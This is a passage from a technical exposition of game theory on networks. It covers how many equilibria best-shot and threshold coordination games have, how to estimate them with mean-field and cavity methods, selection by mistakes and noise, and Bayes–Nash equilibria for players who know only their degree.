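4. Divide by the total weight, D = (1 − r₁)² + (1 − r₀₀)². All players have the same degree, so the shares are the same everywhere. They must satisfy r₁ = (1 − r₁)²/D, r₀₀ = r₀²/D and r₀ = 1 − r₁ − r₀₀. The solution is r₁ = 0.372, r₀ = 0.443 and r₀₀ = 0.185.
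5. Put a player back with all three of its neighbours. The weight of the cases where it contributes is (1 − r₁)³ = 0.247. The weight of the cases where it does not is (1 − r₀₀)³ − r₀³ = 0.454. The density is therefore 0.247/0.702 = 0.352.
6. Combine the weights into a count. Each player contributes a factor of 0.702, but this counts every link twice, once from each end. The correction for one link is the probability that the branches at its two ends are compatible, r₀² + 2r₁(r₀ + r₀₀) = 0.663. There are 3/2 links per player, so the entropy is s = ln 0.702 − (3/2) ln 0.663 = 0.262.

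With 100 players, there are about exp(100 × 0.262) ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ equilibria among roughly 10³⁰ profiles. Most of these equilibria have densities close to 0.352. To count the equilibria at other densities, Dall'Asta and colleagues multiply the weight of each profile by e^(−μ) for every contributor. A positive μ favors equilibria with fewer contributors, and a negative μ favors those with more. Solving their equations for the densities of interest gives the following estimates.

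| Regular network, three neighbours each | Density | Entropy s | Equilibria for 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean field | 0.318 | 0.231 | about 1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Most common density | 0.352 | 0.262 | about 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Settling in random order | 0.375 | 0.250 | about 7 × 10¹⁰ |

Equilibria exist at densities from about 0.264 to about 0.458, although the upper limit is less certain because the equations stop converging above 0.425. Dall'Asta and colleagues checked the entropy curve for networks in which each node has four neighbours against an independent estimate from simulations, and the two agreed.

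Knowing that the density is 0.375 only cuts the number of candidate equilibria from about 2 × 10¹¹ to about 7 × 10¹⁰. Counting equilibria also does not predict which one the players reach. Players who settle in random order consistently end up at a higher density than the one most common among the equilibria because, as in the ring of six, the process makes some equilibria more likely than others.

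### What the density says about one player

When everyone has the same degree, the density of contributors gives only a base rate. If players on the degree-3 network settle in random order, each contributes with probability 0.375, and a player's position does not change that probability much.

As in the ring, seeing what a neighbour does is far more informative. If a neighbour does not contribute, the player's probability of contributing rises to ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.6 at a density of ρ = 0.375, because all contributors' links lead to non-contributors.

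On a large network of this kind, a particular player may either contribute or not at any density strictly between the two limits. If a non-contributor in any equilibrium is made to contribute and kept contributing while the others adjust, its contributing neighbours, of whom there are at most three, stop. They have at most six other neighbours between them, and those who have lost their only contributor may start. Dall'Asta and colleagues prove that the changes go no further. So at most ten players change their action, and the number of contributors changes by at most four, regardless of the network's size. A contributor can be turned into a non-contributor by making one of its neighbours contribute instead.

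They also prove that a sequence of such changes can lead from any equilibrium to any other. The changes stay small only when no player has very many neighbours. On a star network, for example, switching the centre player's action switches everyone else's too.

A player's degree better predicts whether they contribute when degrees differ across players. On a Poisson network, if a player with k neighbours moves when the density is ρ(t), they contribute with probability (1 − ρ(t))^k. Averaging this probability over all possible times of moving gives the random-order figures below, for an average degree of 4.

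| Number of neighbours | Degree-based mean field | Settling in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| All players | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The degree-based mean field predicts a contribution rate that is close for players with one or two neighbours but much too low for those with many. Knowing a player's degree helps modestly in predicting whether they contribute. An observer who knows only that the density of contributors is 0.402 does best to guess that nobody contributes, which is right for about 60 per cent of players. An observer who also knows the degrees does best to guess that only players with up to two neighbours contribute, which is right for about 67 per cent.

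The simulations of Cimini and colleagues show the same gradual decline of contributions with degree, not the sharp cut-off that theory predicts for players who know only how many neighbours they have. On scale-free networks, in which most players have few neighbours and a few have very many, the density of contributors was higher than on Poisson networks with the same average degree, because more players had few neighbours to rely on. It rose further when players with few links were mostly linked to players with many, who seldom contribute.

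### Selection by rare mistakes

Players who always play best responses stay in the first equilibrium they reach. If they occasionally make mistakes, they move between equilibria, and over a long time they may spend far longer in some than in others. In *Stochastic stability in best shot network games*, Boncinelli and Pin (2012) ask which equilibria are stochastically stable, meaning that the share of time players spend in them does not fall to zero as mistakes become extremely rare.

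Which equilibria are stochastically stable depends on the type of mistake players make. An earlier version of the paper, Boncinelli and Pin's *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game* (2010), gives an example with five commuters. Ann and Eve do not know each other, but both are friends with Bob, Cindy and Dan, who do not know one another either. Anyone will give a friend a lift, and people drive only if none of their friends does. In one equilibrium Ann and Eve drive, and in the other Bob, Cindy and Dan do.

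Suppose the only thing that can go wrong is that a contributor's car breaks down and they stop driving. If only Ann's car fails, Bob, Cindy and Dan can still ride with Eve, so nobody else changes plans and Ann waits for the repair. The group switches to three drivers only if both cars are out of action at once, and switches back only if all three are. If a breakdown has a small probability ε, the group leaves the two-driver equilibrium with a probability of order ε² and the three-driver equilibrium with a probability of order ε³. As ε shrinks, the group spends almost all its time with three drivers, the more expensive arrangement.

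Boncinelli and Pin prove that, in general, if the only errors are contributors stopping, the stochastically stable equilibria are those with the most contributors. Part of the reason is that a single error of this kind cannot lower the number of contributors once players have readjusted. When a contributor stops, this affects only that player and the neighbours who had no other contributor next to them, and at least one of these players must contribute before everyone is satisfied again.

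The opposite mistake is to drive despite having been offered a lift. If Bob does this in the two-driver equilibrium, Ann and Eve can leave their cars at home, and Cindy and Dan then have to drive. If Ann does it in the three-driver equilibrium, Bob, Cindy and Dan can stop driving, and Eve then has to drive. One mistake is enough to move from either equilibrium to the other, so both are stochastically stable. In general, if this is the only kind of mistake, or if it is likely enough relative to the other kind, every equilibrium is stochastically stable, so considering mistakes does not narrow the choice of equilibrium.

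Boncinelli and Pin list all 132 equilibria of the game on one random network of 20 players with four neighbours each. One equilibrium has four contributors, 17 have five, 81 have six, 32 have seven and one has eight. If the only mistakes are contributors stopping, play in the long run concentrates on the equilibrium with eight contributors, so selection by mistakes predicts the action of all 20 players. The mean-field density on such a network is 0.276, or between five and six contributors.

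For a large Poisson network with average degree 4, the same selection would push the density towards the top of the range, near 0.5. But this result holds in the limit where mistakes are extremely rare and players have unlimited time, and it gives no estimate of how long a large network would take to approach that density.

### Reaching the cheapest equilibria

As in the ring of six, the best equilibrium for the group is the one with the fewest contributors. *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game* (Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour, 2010) explains that finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of players.

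On a star network, choosing the players with the most links as contributors gives the equilibrium with the fewest contributors, but this can fail on other networks. In one example, a scale-free network of 20 players has 48 equilibria, with between four and 12 contributors. In one of the two equilibria with four contributors, a player with ten links does not contribute, while two of the contributors have only three links each.

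One proposed procedure lets a planner who can see what players do, but does not know the network, search for equilibria with fewer contributors. At each step, the planner pays a randomly chosen non-contributor to contribute and lets the others adjust to a new equilibrium. If it has fewer contributors, the planner keeps it. If it has d more, the planner keeps it with probability t^(−εd), which declines with the step number t at a rate set by the planner's choice of the constant ε, and otherwise pays the players to go back. Accepting some increases early on prevents the process from getting stuck in an equilibrium that no single step can improve.

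If ε is small enough, the procedure is certain to reach an equilibrium with the fewest contributors, given unlimited time. The guaranteed threshold for ε is 1 divided by the product of the number of equilibria and the difference between the largest and smallest numbers of contributors. Another of the paper's 20-player networks has 128 equilibria with between four and eight contributors, so the threshold is 1/512. At that value, after a million steps, the planner would still accept 97 per cent of the changes that add one contributor.

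In practice the planner has to use a larger ε and give up the guarantee. Dall'Asta and colleagues tested values from 10 to 1,000 times the threshold on 50 regular and 50 scale-free networks of 20 players each. On the regular networks, at least half of the runs ended in an equilibrium with the fewest possible contributors, even at 1,000 times the threshold. Results were worse on the scale-free networks, because the process could get stuck in equilibria with many more contributors than the minimum.

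On large regular networks, computer searches find equilibria in which the share of players who contribute is close to the theoretical minimum. When each player has three neighbours, the lowest share that Dall'Asta and colleagues found in their 2009 paper was 0.267, compared with a predicted minimum of 0.264. When players decide in random order, the share is 0.375, so about 40 per cent more of them contribute than in the equilibrium with the fewest contributors that the search found.

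## Coordination with thresholds on random networks

Unlike the best-shot game, a coordination game has strategic complements, as with a messaging app that is worth installing only if enough friends use it. In *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, Dall'Asta (2021) gives each player a threshold θ between 0 and 1. A player with k neighbours who adopts earns one unit for each neighbour who also adopts, and one who does not earns θk whatever the others do. Adopting is therefore the best response when at least θk neighbours adopt.

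In a network where everyone has four neighbours and the threshold θ is 0.35, θk is 1.4, so a player adopts if two or more neighbours do. Any θ above 0.25 and up to 0.5 gives the same rule. Nobody adopting and everybody adopting are both equilibria, but every player is better off in the second, earning 4 instead of 1.4.

Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022) prove in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* that players in such games almost surely reach an equilibrium if they revise their choices one at a time in random order, even if some imitate while others best-respond. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

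### The average player with four neighbours

If each neighbour adopts independently with probability ρ, the chance that at least two of four do is 6ρ² − 8ρ³ + 3ρ⁴. The mean-field condition is

ρ = 6ρ² − 8ρ³ + 3ρ⁴.

The equation's solutions between 0 and 1 are 0, (5 − √13)/6 ≈ 0.232, and 1. The middle one is unstable. At a density of 0.20, adopting is best for 18.1 per cent of players, so the density falls to 0. At 0.25, adopting is best for 26.2 per cent, so the density rises to 1.

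Como, Rossi and Fagnani (2016) prove in *Threshold models of cascades in large-scale networks* that this pattern is general. If everyone has k neighbours and adopts when at least r of them do, with r at least 2 and less than k, the equation has exactly three solutions, which are 0, 1 and a value in between. At the middle solution the right-hand side is steeper than the left, so any small deviation grows. In the example, if the density of adopters is 0.01 above the middle solution, adopting is the best choice for a share of players about 0.016 above it.

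The average-player calculation therefore gives two lasting outcomes, and the starting density determines which one occurs. In either outcome, the density tells us what every player does, so the prediction would be complete if these were the only equilibria.

### Loops, pockets and holdouts

Suppose the only adopters are the members of a closed loop, and no outsider is linked to two of them. This is an equilibrium, because each member has two adopting neighbours and does best to adopt, while each outsider has at most one and does best to stay out. There are many equilibria like it. A large random network with four neighbours per player contains on average 4.5 triangles, about ten loops of four players and 24 loops of five, however large the population is, and the numbers rise steeply with the length of the loop. Adoption by two loops that are far enough apart is also an equilibrium.

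Stephen Morris described all the equilibria of games in which every player has the same threshold θ. As Como and colleagues restate his result, at least a fraction θ of each adopter's neighbours must be adopters, and less than a fraction θ of each non-adopter's neighbours must be. If each player has four neighbours and θ = 0.35, an adopter needs at least two adopting neighbours and a non-adopter needs at least three non-adopting neighbours. Finding all the equilibria on an arbitrary network is computationally hard.

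This difference between needing two fellow adopters and needing three fellow holdouts explains much of what Dall'Asta finds on random networks. A small group of players in a large random network rarely has many more links than members. A small group of adopters is possible because a loop gives each member two neighbors with only one link per member. A small group of holdouts would need at least 1.5 links per member, since each needs three fellow holdouts, and a large random network has almost no such groups. So equilibria can exist with very few adopters but, apart from the one where everyone adopts, not with very few holdouts.

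If everyone has three neighbours and θ is 0.4, a player again needs two adopting neighbours to adopt. A player also needs two non-adopting neighbours to not adopt, so a loop of players can sustain either action. Dall'Asta finds equilibria at every density from 0 to 1 in this case. Both actions have the same requirement, so the entropy curve is symmetric and peaks at density 1/2, where the cavity method gives s = 0.235, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ equilibria for 100 players.

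With four neighbours and θ = 0.35, Dall'Asta finds a band of partial equilibria that starts at density 0 and ends well short of 1, and full adoption stands alone above it. He searched finite networks for equilibria in the gap and found none. Solving his equations gives these estimates:

| Density | Entropy s | Equilibria for 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.134 | about 7 × 10⁵ |
| 0.28 | 0.182 | about 8 × 10⁷ |
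| 0.42 | 0.140 | about 1 × 10⁶ |
| 0.54 | 0.075 | about 2,000 |
| 0.63 | 0.018 | about 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The entropy reaches zero near a density of 0.67. Dall'Asta warns that the equations may be less accurate close to this density, where players' actions are strongly correlated over long distances.

The mean-field equation does not predict the band because, as in the best-shot game, some players in it want to switch at every density between 0 and 1. Even at 0.232, where the density stays constant, 18 per cent of the population are adopters who want to stop and another 18 per cent are non-adopters who want to start.

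At the most common density, 0.28, an observer who knows only the density can give each player a 28 per cent chance of adopting. Seeing one neighbour adopt raises that player's chance to 64 per cent, and seeing one neighbour not adopt lowers it to 14 per cent. In the best-shot game, these observations have the opposite effects.

### What best responses reach

Dall'Asta simulated best responses on networks of 50,000 players with four neighbours each, varying the fraction of randomly chosen players who adopted at the start. When this fraction was low, play ended in equilibria where only some players adopted, and the final fraction of adopters rose with the starting fraction. Above a critical starting fraction, the outcome jumped to full adoption.

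Two simpler processes narrow down where the jump can be. In the first, players who adopt never stop. This process always ends with at least as many adopters as best responses from the same starting profile. Let ρ₀ be the starting density and h the probability that a neighbour adopts without any help from the player itself. The neighbour has three other neighbours, and needs two of them, so

h = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀)(3h² − 2h³).

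If initial adopters are chosen at random with density ρ₀ below 1/9, the equation for h has a solution below 1 and best responses cannot lead to full adoption. For example, a starting density of 0.10 gives h = 1/6, and only 22 per cent of players end up adopting.

In the second process, players who stop never start again. If ρ₀ is above 1/3, some of the original adopters still continue, because each has two neighbours who also continue. When ρ₀ is 0.40, about 6 per cent of the population are original adopters who will never want to stop, whatever the order of moves, so adoption cannot die out.

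Neither argument settles the outcome when the starting density is between 1/9 and 1/3, a range that includes the mean-field boundary of 0.232. The mean-field average predicts the outcome roughly correctly when the starting density is far from this boundary, but it has no counterpart to the partial equilibria.

### Tracking a player together with its neighbours

A finer calculation, the approximate master equation, does reproduce the simulations. It sorts players by their own action and by how many of their neighbours adopt, which makes ten groups if everyone has four neighbours. The calculation then follows the flows between the groups:

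1. A player whose action is not a best response switches at a fixed rate, which moves it to a group with the other action.
2. When one of a player's neighbours switches, the player moves to a group with one more or one fewer adopting neighbour.
3. The calculation estimates how often neighbours switch from the current size of the groups who want to switch.

Dall'Asta reports very good agreement with the simulated densities, including the jump. Steps 1 and 3 explain this agreement. Once the groups who want to switch are empty, the estimated rate at which neighbours switch is also zero, and play stops. Play can therefore stop at any density where the remaining groups are all content. The naive mean field keeps redrawing each player's neighbours, so at intermediate densities it always has players who want to switch.

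The master equation also follows the average simulated outcome closely when thresholds vary. Dall'Asta drew thresholds from a normal distribution, started half the players as adopters, and ran 10,000 simulations on networks of 10,000 players for each setting. The naive mean field did as badly as the Bayes–Nash predictions for players who know only their own degree.

Dall'Asta also proposes that best responses stop where they do because players change only when they must. Play therefore tends to stop as soon as everyone is barely content, and many players would then change their action if a single neighbour did. His second approximation uses this idea to separate players who would keep their action without a given neighbour from players whose choice depends on that neighbour. It fits about as well as the master equation. When play ends in a partial equilibrium, a positive share of links join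 two players who depend on each other in this way, and the assumption of independent neighbours leaves out these pairs.

### Cimini's critical value

Cimini studies a version of the game in which an adopter earns α for each adopting neighbour and pays a cost c, and a non-adopter earns nothing. Adopting is best if more than c/α neighbours adopt. This threshold is the same for everyone, however many neighbours they have, whereas Dall'Asta's players need a fixed share of their neighbours to adopt.

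For players who imitate, the mean-field calculation is short. With an average degree of m, an adopter earns αmρ − c on average. Adoption spreads if this is positive at the start and dies out if it is negative. The critical value of α is therefore

α_c = c/(mρ₀).

With c = 1/2, m = 9 and half the players adopting at first, α_c is 0.111. Simulations by Cimini and colleagues on Poisson networks show the predicted jump from no adoption to full adoption, but at an α somewhat below α_c. The gap closes as the average degree grows.

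The degree-based mean field explains the direction of this error. Players with many links are over-represented among neighbours, and they gain more from adopting. The calculation replaces m with the average squared degree divided by the average degree, which is m + 1 on a Poisson network. This lowers the critical value in the example from 0.111 to 0.100, and the correction shrinks as m grows.

On networks with hubs the correction is much larger. Cimini and colleagues used scale-free networks of N players, each with between three and √N neighbours. With the same c and ρ₀, the degree-based critical value is about 0.10 for 1,000 players, 0.06 for 10,000 and 0.02 for a million. It tends to zero because the largest hubs gain neighbours as the network grows, so some hub will find it worthwhile to adopt however small α is. In simulations the transition also starts at ever smaller α as the network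 grows, but under imitation the density rises gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump.

Cimini's approximation for very large networks of this kind also predicts which players adopt under best responses. At α = 0.05, a player needs more than ten adopting neighbours. In the solution, 30 per cent of all links lead to adopters, so players with more than about 33 neighbours expect more than ten adopters among them. These hubs make up less than 3 per cent of the population. Someone who knew only that the density of adopters was 0.03 would predict that any given player stays out, which is wrong for every hub.

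Hubs adopt first here because a player adopts once a given number of neighbours have. If the requirement is instead a share of neighbours, hubs are among the hardest players to win over. In line with this, Dall'Asta finds that in equilibria with few adopters, most adopters have few neighbours, and that on networks with hubs, almost none of the adopters are hubs. Changing the payoffs so that the requirement is a share rather than a number can therefore reverse a prediction based on degree, even though the change makes no difference on a network where everyone has the same degree.

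### Is there a stable density in the middle?

For best responses, Cimini argues that a range of starting densities leads to a stable intermediate density of 1/2. He uses the binomial equation above for players with m neighbours, with the required number of neighbours set by c/α, and solves it by replacing the binomial probability with a step. Nobody wants to adopt if ρ is below c/(αm), everybody does if ρ is above it, and half do if ρ is close to it. In the last case the equation becomes dρ/dt = q(1/2 − ρ), where q is again the share of players who reconsider in each round, and the solution is ρ = 1/2.

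The binomial equation has no such solution. By the theorem of Como and colleagues, its only middle solution is unstable, and in the example with four neighbours it is 0.232. The step does not support the claim either, because the factor of one half applies only next to the critical density. As soon as ρ moves towards 1/2, the equation changes and the density continues to 1. If the critical density is 1/2, any small deviation from it grows.

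The step also misplaces the boundary. With four neighbours, it puts the critical starting density at 0.35 when c/α = 1.4 and at 0.475 when c/α = 1.9. In both cases players need two adopting neighbours, so their best responses are the same and the binomial boundary is 0.232.

Cimini and colleagues found that play on Poisson networks can end in many equilibria at intermediate densities, just above the jump. These are partial equilibria like Dall'Asta's, in which players keep the same action because of who their neighbours are. These equilibria cannot appear as stable solutions of a single equation for the density.

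A mean-field equation can have a stable middle solution if players differ enough. Como and colleagues give an example in which 45 per cent of players watch 14 others and adopt if three of them do, while the remaining 55 per cent watch 11 others and adopt only if nine do. The equation has five solutions for the density of adopters, at 0, 0.14, 0.45, 0.81 and 1. From any start between 0.14 and 0.81, the density goes to 0.45. At that point 98 per cent of the first type adopt and fewer than 2 per cent of the second, so a player's type almost determines its action. Simulations with 2,000 players followed the predicted steps at 0, 0.45 and 1.

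### When the average is reliable

The players in that example watch others who need not watch them back. Como and colleagues prove that the mean-field average is accurate for networks with such one-way links. They let all players update at once and draw a network at random, given how many others each player watches and how many adopters each needs. For any fixed number of rounds, as the population grows, the true density of adopters stays as close as one likes to the solution of the mean-field recursion on all but a vanishing share of such networks.

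One-way links matter because a player's choice then almost never affects that player's own later choices. The neighbours' choices depend on players far away and are independent of each other, which is the mean-field assumption. On a network with two-way links, two neighbours can keep each other adopting. For these networks the proof covers only players who never reverse their adoption, and it uses the recursion that leaves out the link back to the player. When adoption is permanent and a player adopts once two of its four neighbours have, full adoption requires about 5 per cent of players to adopt at the start on one-way networks and 11 per cent on two-way networks.

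The predictions are weakest near the boundary between the two outcomes. In simulations by Como and colleagues, 2,000 players each watched seven others and adopted if at least three of them did. The middle solution for this case is a fraction of adopters of 0.256. Every run that started at 0.246 ended with no adopters, and every run that started at 0.266 ended with full adoption. When runs started at 0.256, half ended with no adopters and half with full adoption, after delays of different lengths.

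With two-way links, the average becomes more accurate as the network gets denser. In the densest network everyone is linked to everyone, as in Mark Granovetter's 1978 model of riots. Let F(ρ) be the share of players whose threshold is at most ρ. In a large population each player sees the same density, so an equilibrium density must satisfy ρ = F(ρ). Dall'Asta shows that the average number of equilibria near a solution is e^(−F′)/|1 − F′|, where F′ is the slope of F there. If the slope is 1/2, the average is about 1.2 equilibria, whatever the number of players.

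On a random network with average degree z, he uses a rough argument about pairs to estimate how much freedom remains:

1. When one neighbour switches, this tips a given player with probability of about F′/z.
2. Two linked players can therefore hold each other in either action with probability of about (F′/z)².
3. The network has Nz/2 links, so about N(F′)²/(2z) pairs can go either way. If they are independent, the number of equilibria is 2 to that power.

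For 10,000 players with 20 neighbours each and a slope of 1/2, there are about 62 such pairs and 2⁶² equilibria. All of these equilibria have nearly the same density, because switching every pair changes the actions of only about 1.2 per cent of the population. With 40 neighbours, the range of densities is half as wide. The estimate holds only when z is large, since on sparse networks one pair's switch can cause others to switch.

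When the band is narrow, the average therefore predicts the density well, even though the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the population. The actions of players in the free pairs remain unpredictable, but there are few such players.

Equilibria can exist at every density even when players have many neighbours, if all the links are local. Dall'Asta simulated 10,000 players in a ring of cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else, with 10, 40 or 100 players in each. Even in the largest cliques, where each player has about a hundred neighbours, equilibria exist at every density because a whole clique can adopt while the next one does not. The final density depended more steeply on the starting density when cliques were larger. In a single clique of all players, the final density jumps from 0 to 1 when the starting density passes the threshold θ.

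### Cascades from a single adopter

So far, a small group of adopters could not spread adoption through a whole network with four neighbours per player, because one adopting neighbour was not enough to make a player adopt. If θ is at most 1/4, one is enough, and a single adopter sets off a cascade that reaches everyone connected to it, directly or through others. On such a network the partial equilibria disappear, leaving only no adoption and full adoption.

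On networks with unequal degrees, some players follow a single neighbour and others do not. The network scientist Duncan Watts found the condition under which a cascade can spread widely, and Dall'Asta derives it again from the stability of the equilibrium without adopters. Follow a link from an adopter to a player with k neighbours. If that player adopts, it has k − 1 other links through which adoption can continue. Links lead to players in proportion to their degree, so the average number of onward links to newly persuaded players is

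Σ pₖ · k(k − 1)/z · F(1/k),

where pₖ is the share of players with k neighbours, z the average degree and F(1/k) the share of players whose threshold is at most 1/k. A cascade can spread if this number is above 1.

On a Poisson network where everyone has threshold θ = 0.18, only players with up to five neighbours follow a single adopter. At an average degree of 5, each early adopter leads on average to 1.33 more, so a cascade can spread. This number stays above 1 for average degrees between about 1.0 and 5.8. Below that range the network is split into small pieces, and above it too few players have five or fewer neighbours.

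For some thresholds, the naive mean field wrongly predicts that adoption takes off. At θ = 0.22 and an average degree of 5, only players with up to four neighbours follow a single adopter, and Watts's number is 0.62, so a small group of adopters dies out or stays small. The naive equation gives 1.33 because it counts the link through which adoption arrived as if it were available again, and ignores that links seldom lead to players with few neighbours.

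Dall'Asta finds that on Poisson networks the set of equilibria hardly changes at the boundary of the cascade region. Large numbers of equilibria with few adopters exist on both sides. Inside the region, best responses lead away from these equilibria after a small disturbance, whereas outside it best responses can settle in them.

### Selection by noise

As in the best-shot game, rare mistakes can make some equilibria more likely than others in the long run. Dall'Asta uses the logit rule, under which a player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff). When β is large, mistakes are rare, and those that reduce the player's payoff most are the rarest.

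Like the game with graded contributions, this one has a potential. It changes by the same amount as the payoff of any player who switches:

V = (number of links between two adopters) − (sum of θk over all adopters).

As β goes to infinity, the network is almost always in a profile with the highest potential. The potential V is 0 when nobody adopts and NK(1/2 − θ) when everybody adopts and has K neighbours. Full adoption is therefore selected if θ is below 1/2, and no adoption if θ is above 1/2. Simulations on networks with four neighbours per player show the same switch at 1/2. Everybody would be better off with full adoption for any θ below 1, so when θ is between 1/2 and 1, noise selects the worse of the two outcomes.

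In the example with θ = 0.35, full adoption has a potential of 0.6 per player, and selection by noise predicts that every player adopts. Reaching full adoption can take a long time, however, because small groups of adopters lower the potential. A loop of adopters has one link per member and each member subtracts 1.4, so the potential falls by 0.4 per member. Any small group on a random network lowers the potential by about as much per member, since it has few links besides those of a loop. The potential starts to recover only when adopters make up a sizeable share of the population. Until then, play moves toward full adoption only through mistakes, and the number of mistakes needed grows with the size of the network.

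The earlier work that Dall'Asta reviews is consistent with this. Networks with local links reach the selected equilibrium much faster than random networks, where the time can grow exponentially with the number of players. On a large random network, the starting density can therefore affect play for longer than anyone would observe.

Differences between players can remove the obstacle to leaving the equilibrium with the fewest adopters. Dall'Asta studied networks in which each player has four neighbours and thresholds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a mean threshold of 0.32, most partial equilibria with few adopters have a lower potential than the equilibrium with the fewest, but a path of rising potential still leads away from it. Logit players always escaped it in simulations, even on large networks. At a mean of 0.45, he found no such path, and players can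 remain in the equilibrium with the fewest adopters for a very long time.

Memory has the opposite effect to noise. In fictitious play, players respond to how often each neighbour has adopted so far, rather than to the last round alone. On networks of 10,000 players with four neighbours each, Dall'Asta varied the weight that players put on their initial beliefs. The greater the weight, the more easily play became trapped with few adopters. The starting density needed for full adoption also changed with the weight.

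Reinforcement learners favour actions that have given high payoffs. When fewer than 1 per cent adopted at first and players forgot slowly, they reached full adoption only for mean thresholds up to about the cascade boundary, as best responders do. Players who forgot everything after each round were equivalent to logit players, for whom Dall'Asta expects full adoption at any mean threshold below 1/2.

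## Players who know only how many neighbours they have

In the games so far, players respond to what their neighbours actually do, and the average is a shortcut for the analyst. In the model of Galeotti and colleagues, the players themselves do the averaging because they have to act before they learn who their neighbours will be. Each player knows its own degree and how degrees are distributed in the population. For example, a student planning a diplomatic career may choose which languages to learn with a good idea of how many people the job will involve, but not who they are.

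A strategy in this game assigns an action to each degree. It is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium if no player expects to gain by departing from it when everyone else follows it. Galeotti and colleagues focus on symmetric equilibria, in which all players of the same degree follow the same rule.

### Why contribution falls or rises with degree

If a player's own degree gives no information about its neighbours' degrees, as on a large Poisson network, every player expects each neighbour to act with the same probability. We write Θ for this probability, as in the degree-based mean field.

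In a game of strategic substitutes, an extra neighbour who acts reduces a player's gain from acting, while one who does not act leaves the player's payoff unchanged. A player with k + 1 neighbours therefore has, on average, a weaker reason to act than a player with k. If the player with k + 1 neighbours is willing to act, the player with k strictly prefers to. Equilibrium behaviour therefore has a threshold degree, below which players act and above which they do not. Only players exactly at the threshold can be indifferent.

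With strategic complements, an extra neighbour who acts makes acting more attractive, so players above the threshold act and those below it do not.

Both arguments depend on the assumption about neighbours' degrees. In one of Galeotti and colleagues' examples, players are linked only to others of the same degree, and anyone with a neighbour who acts does best by acting. Players of different degrees then never affect each other, so any assignment of actions to degrees is an equilibrium.

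### The best-shot game with an average degree of 4

In the best-shot game, a player with k neighbours is better off contributing if the probability that none of them contributes, (1 − Θ)^k, is above the cost c. All players with k neighbours hold the same belief about this probability, so they make the same decision. In the degree-based mean field, the same expression is the share of players with k neighbours who contribute.

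One example is a Poisson network with average degree 4 and a cost of 1/2. A random link leads to a player with one, two or three neighbours with probability 0.018, 0.073 and 0.147 respectively.

1. Suppose that only players with up to two neighbours contribute. Then Θ is 0.092, and a player with three neighbours has no contributing neighbour with probability 0.75. This is above 1/2, so players with three neighbours want to contribute.
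2. Suppose that they all do. Then Θ rises to 0.238 and the probability falls to 0.44, so they no longer want to.
3. In equilibrium, players with three neighbours must therefore be indifferent, which requires (1 − Θ)³ = 1/2, or Θ = 0.206. This is the value of Θ if 78 per cent of them contribute.

At Θ = 0.206, the probability that none of a player's neighbours contributes is 0.63 for a player with two neighbours, who contributes, and 0.40 for a player with four, who does not.

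The threshold is therefore degree 3. Players with up to two neighbours make up 23.8 per cent of the population and players with three make up 19.5 per cent, so the density must lie between 0.238 and 0.433. With 78 per cent of the threshold players contributing, the density is 0.391.

The density and a player's degree determine what the player does, except at the threshold degree of three. Players with three neighbours may each contribute with probability 0.78, or 78 per cent of them may contribute for certain while the rest never do. Both arrangements lead to the same beliefs about neighbours. In a population of 100, about 20 players have three neighbours, and there are about 15,500 ways to choose 15 contributors among them.

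The next table compares this equilibrium with the outcome when players can see their neighbours and settle in random order.

| Number of neighbours | Share contributing if players know only their degree | Share contributing after settling in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.17 |
| All players | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The two densities are close only because the cost is 1/2. If contributing costs 0.1, everyone with up to four neighbours contributes and the density is 0.63. If it costs 0.9, the density is 0.16. When players can see their neighbours, the cost makes no difference, and every equilibrium on a large network of this kind has a density between about 0.24 and 0.50.

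Players with more neighbours expect a payoff at least as high as those with fewer. At a cost of 1/2, players with up to three neighbours expect a payoff of 1/2, those with four expect 0.60 and those with eight expect 0.84. Galeotti and colleagues prove that this ordering holds in the threshold equilibrium of any such game where players benefit from their neighbours' actions.

They also prove that adding links never lowers the threshold but makes any given neighbour less likely to contribute. If the average degree rises from 4 to 10, the threshold rises from 3 to 7, and the probability Θ that a given neighbour contributes falls from 0.206 to 0.094.

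### When several thresholds survive

With substitutes, fewer players want to contribute when they expect a higher Θ. The Θ that results from their choices therefore falls as the expected Θ rises, so the two can be equal at only one value. Galeotti and colleagues prove that two-action games of this kind have exactly one symmetric equilibrium if neighbours' degrees are independent.

If players with many neighbours tend to be linked to players with few, the proof shows only that action falls with degree in at least one equilibrium. It may not in others. *Externalities Aggregation in Network Games* (Feri and Pin, 2020) gives an example in which everyone has one or two neighbours, and with probability 0.9 a player's neighbours all have the other degree. Acting costs 0.6 and is worth 1 if no neighbour acts, 1/2 if one does and 1/3 if two do. In one equilibrium, only players with one neighbour act.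 In another, only players with two neighbours act, because a player with one neighbour then expects acting to be worth only 0.55.

With complements, the higher Θ is, the more players want to act, so expected and resulting values can be equal at several points. Suppose that on the same Poisson network acting costs 2.5 and is worth 1 for each neighbour who acts. A player with k neighbours then acts if kΘ is at least 2.5. Four strategies without any randomising are equilibria:

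| Who acts | Probability that a neighbour acts (Θ) | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Players with five or more neighbours | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Players with four or more | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Players with three or more | 0.91 | 0.76 |

Another equilibrium, in which players of one degree are indifferent, lies between each of these and the next, at Θ = 0.5, 0.625 and 0.833. These three are tipping points. If players expect Θ to be slightly above 0.5, everyone with five or more neighbours acts and Θ rises to 0.57. If they expect it to be slightly below 0.5, players with five neighbours drop out, Θ falls to 0.37, players with six drop out, and the process continues until nobody acts. Limiting players' knowledge to their own degree thus leaves only a handful of possible densities, but does not determine which one they will expect. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, two of the model's five creators,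 followed it up in 2007 by studying multiple equilibria in two-action games with different payoffs.

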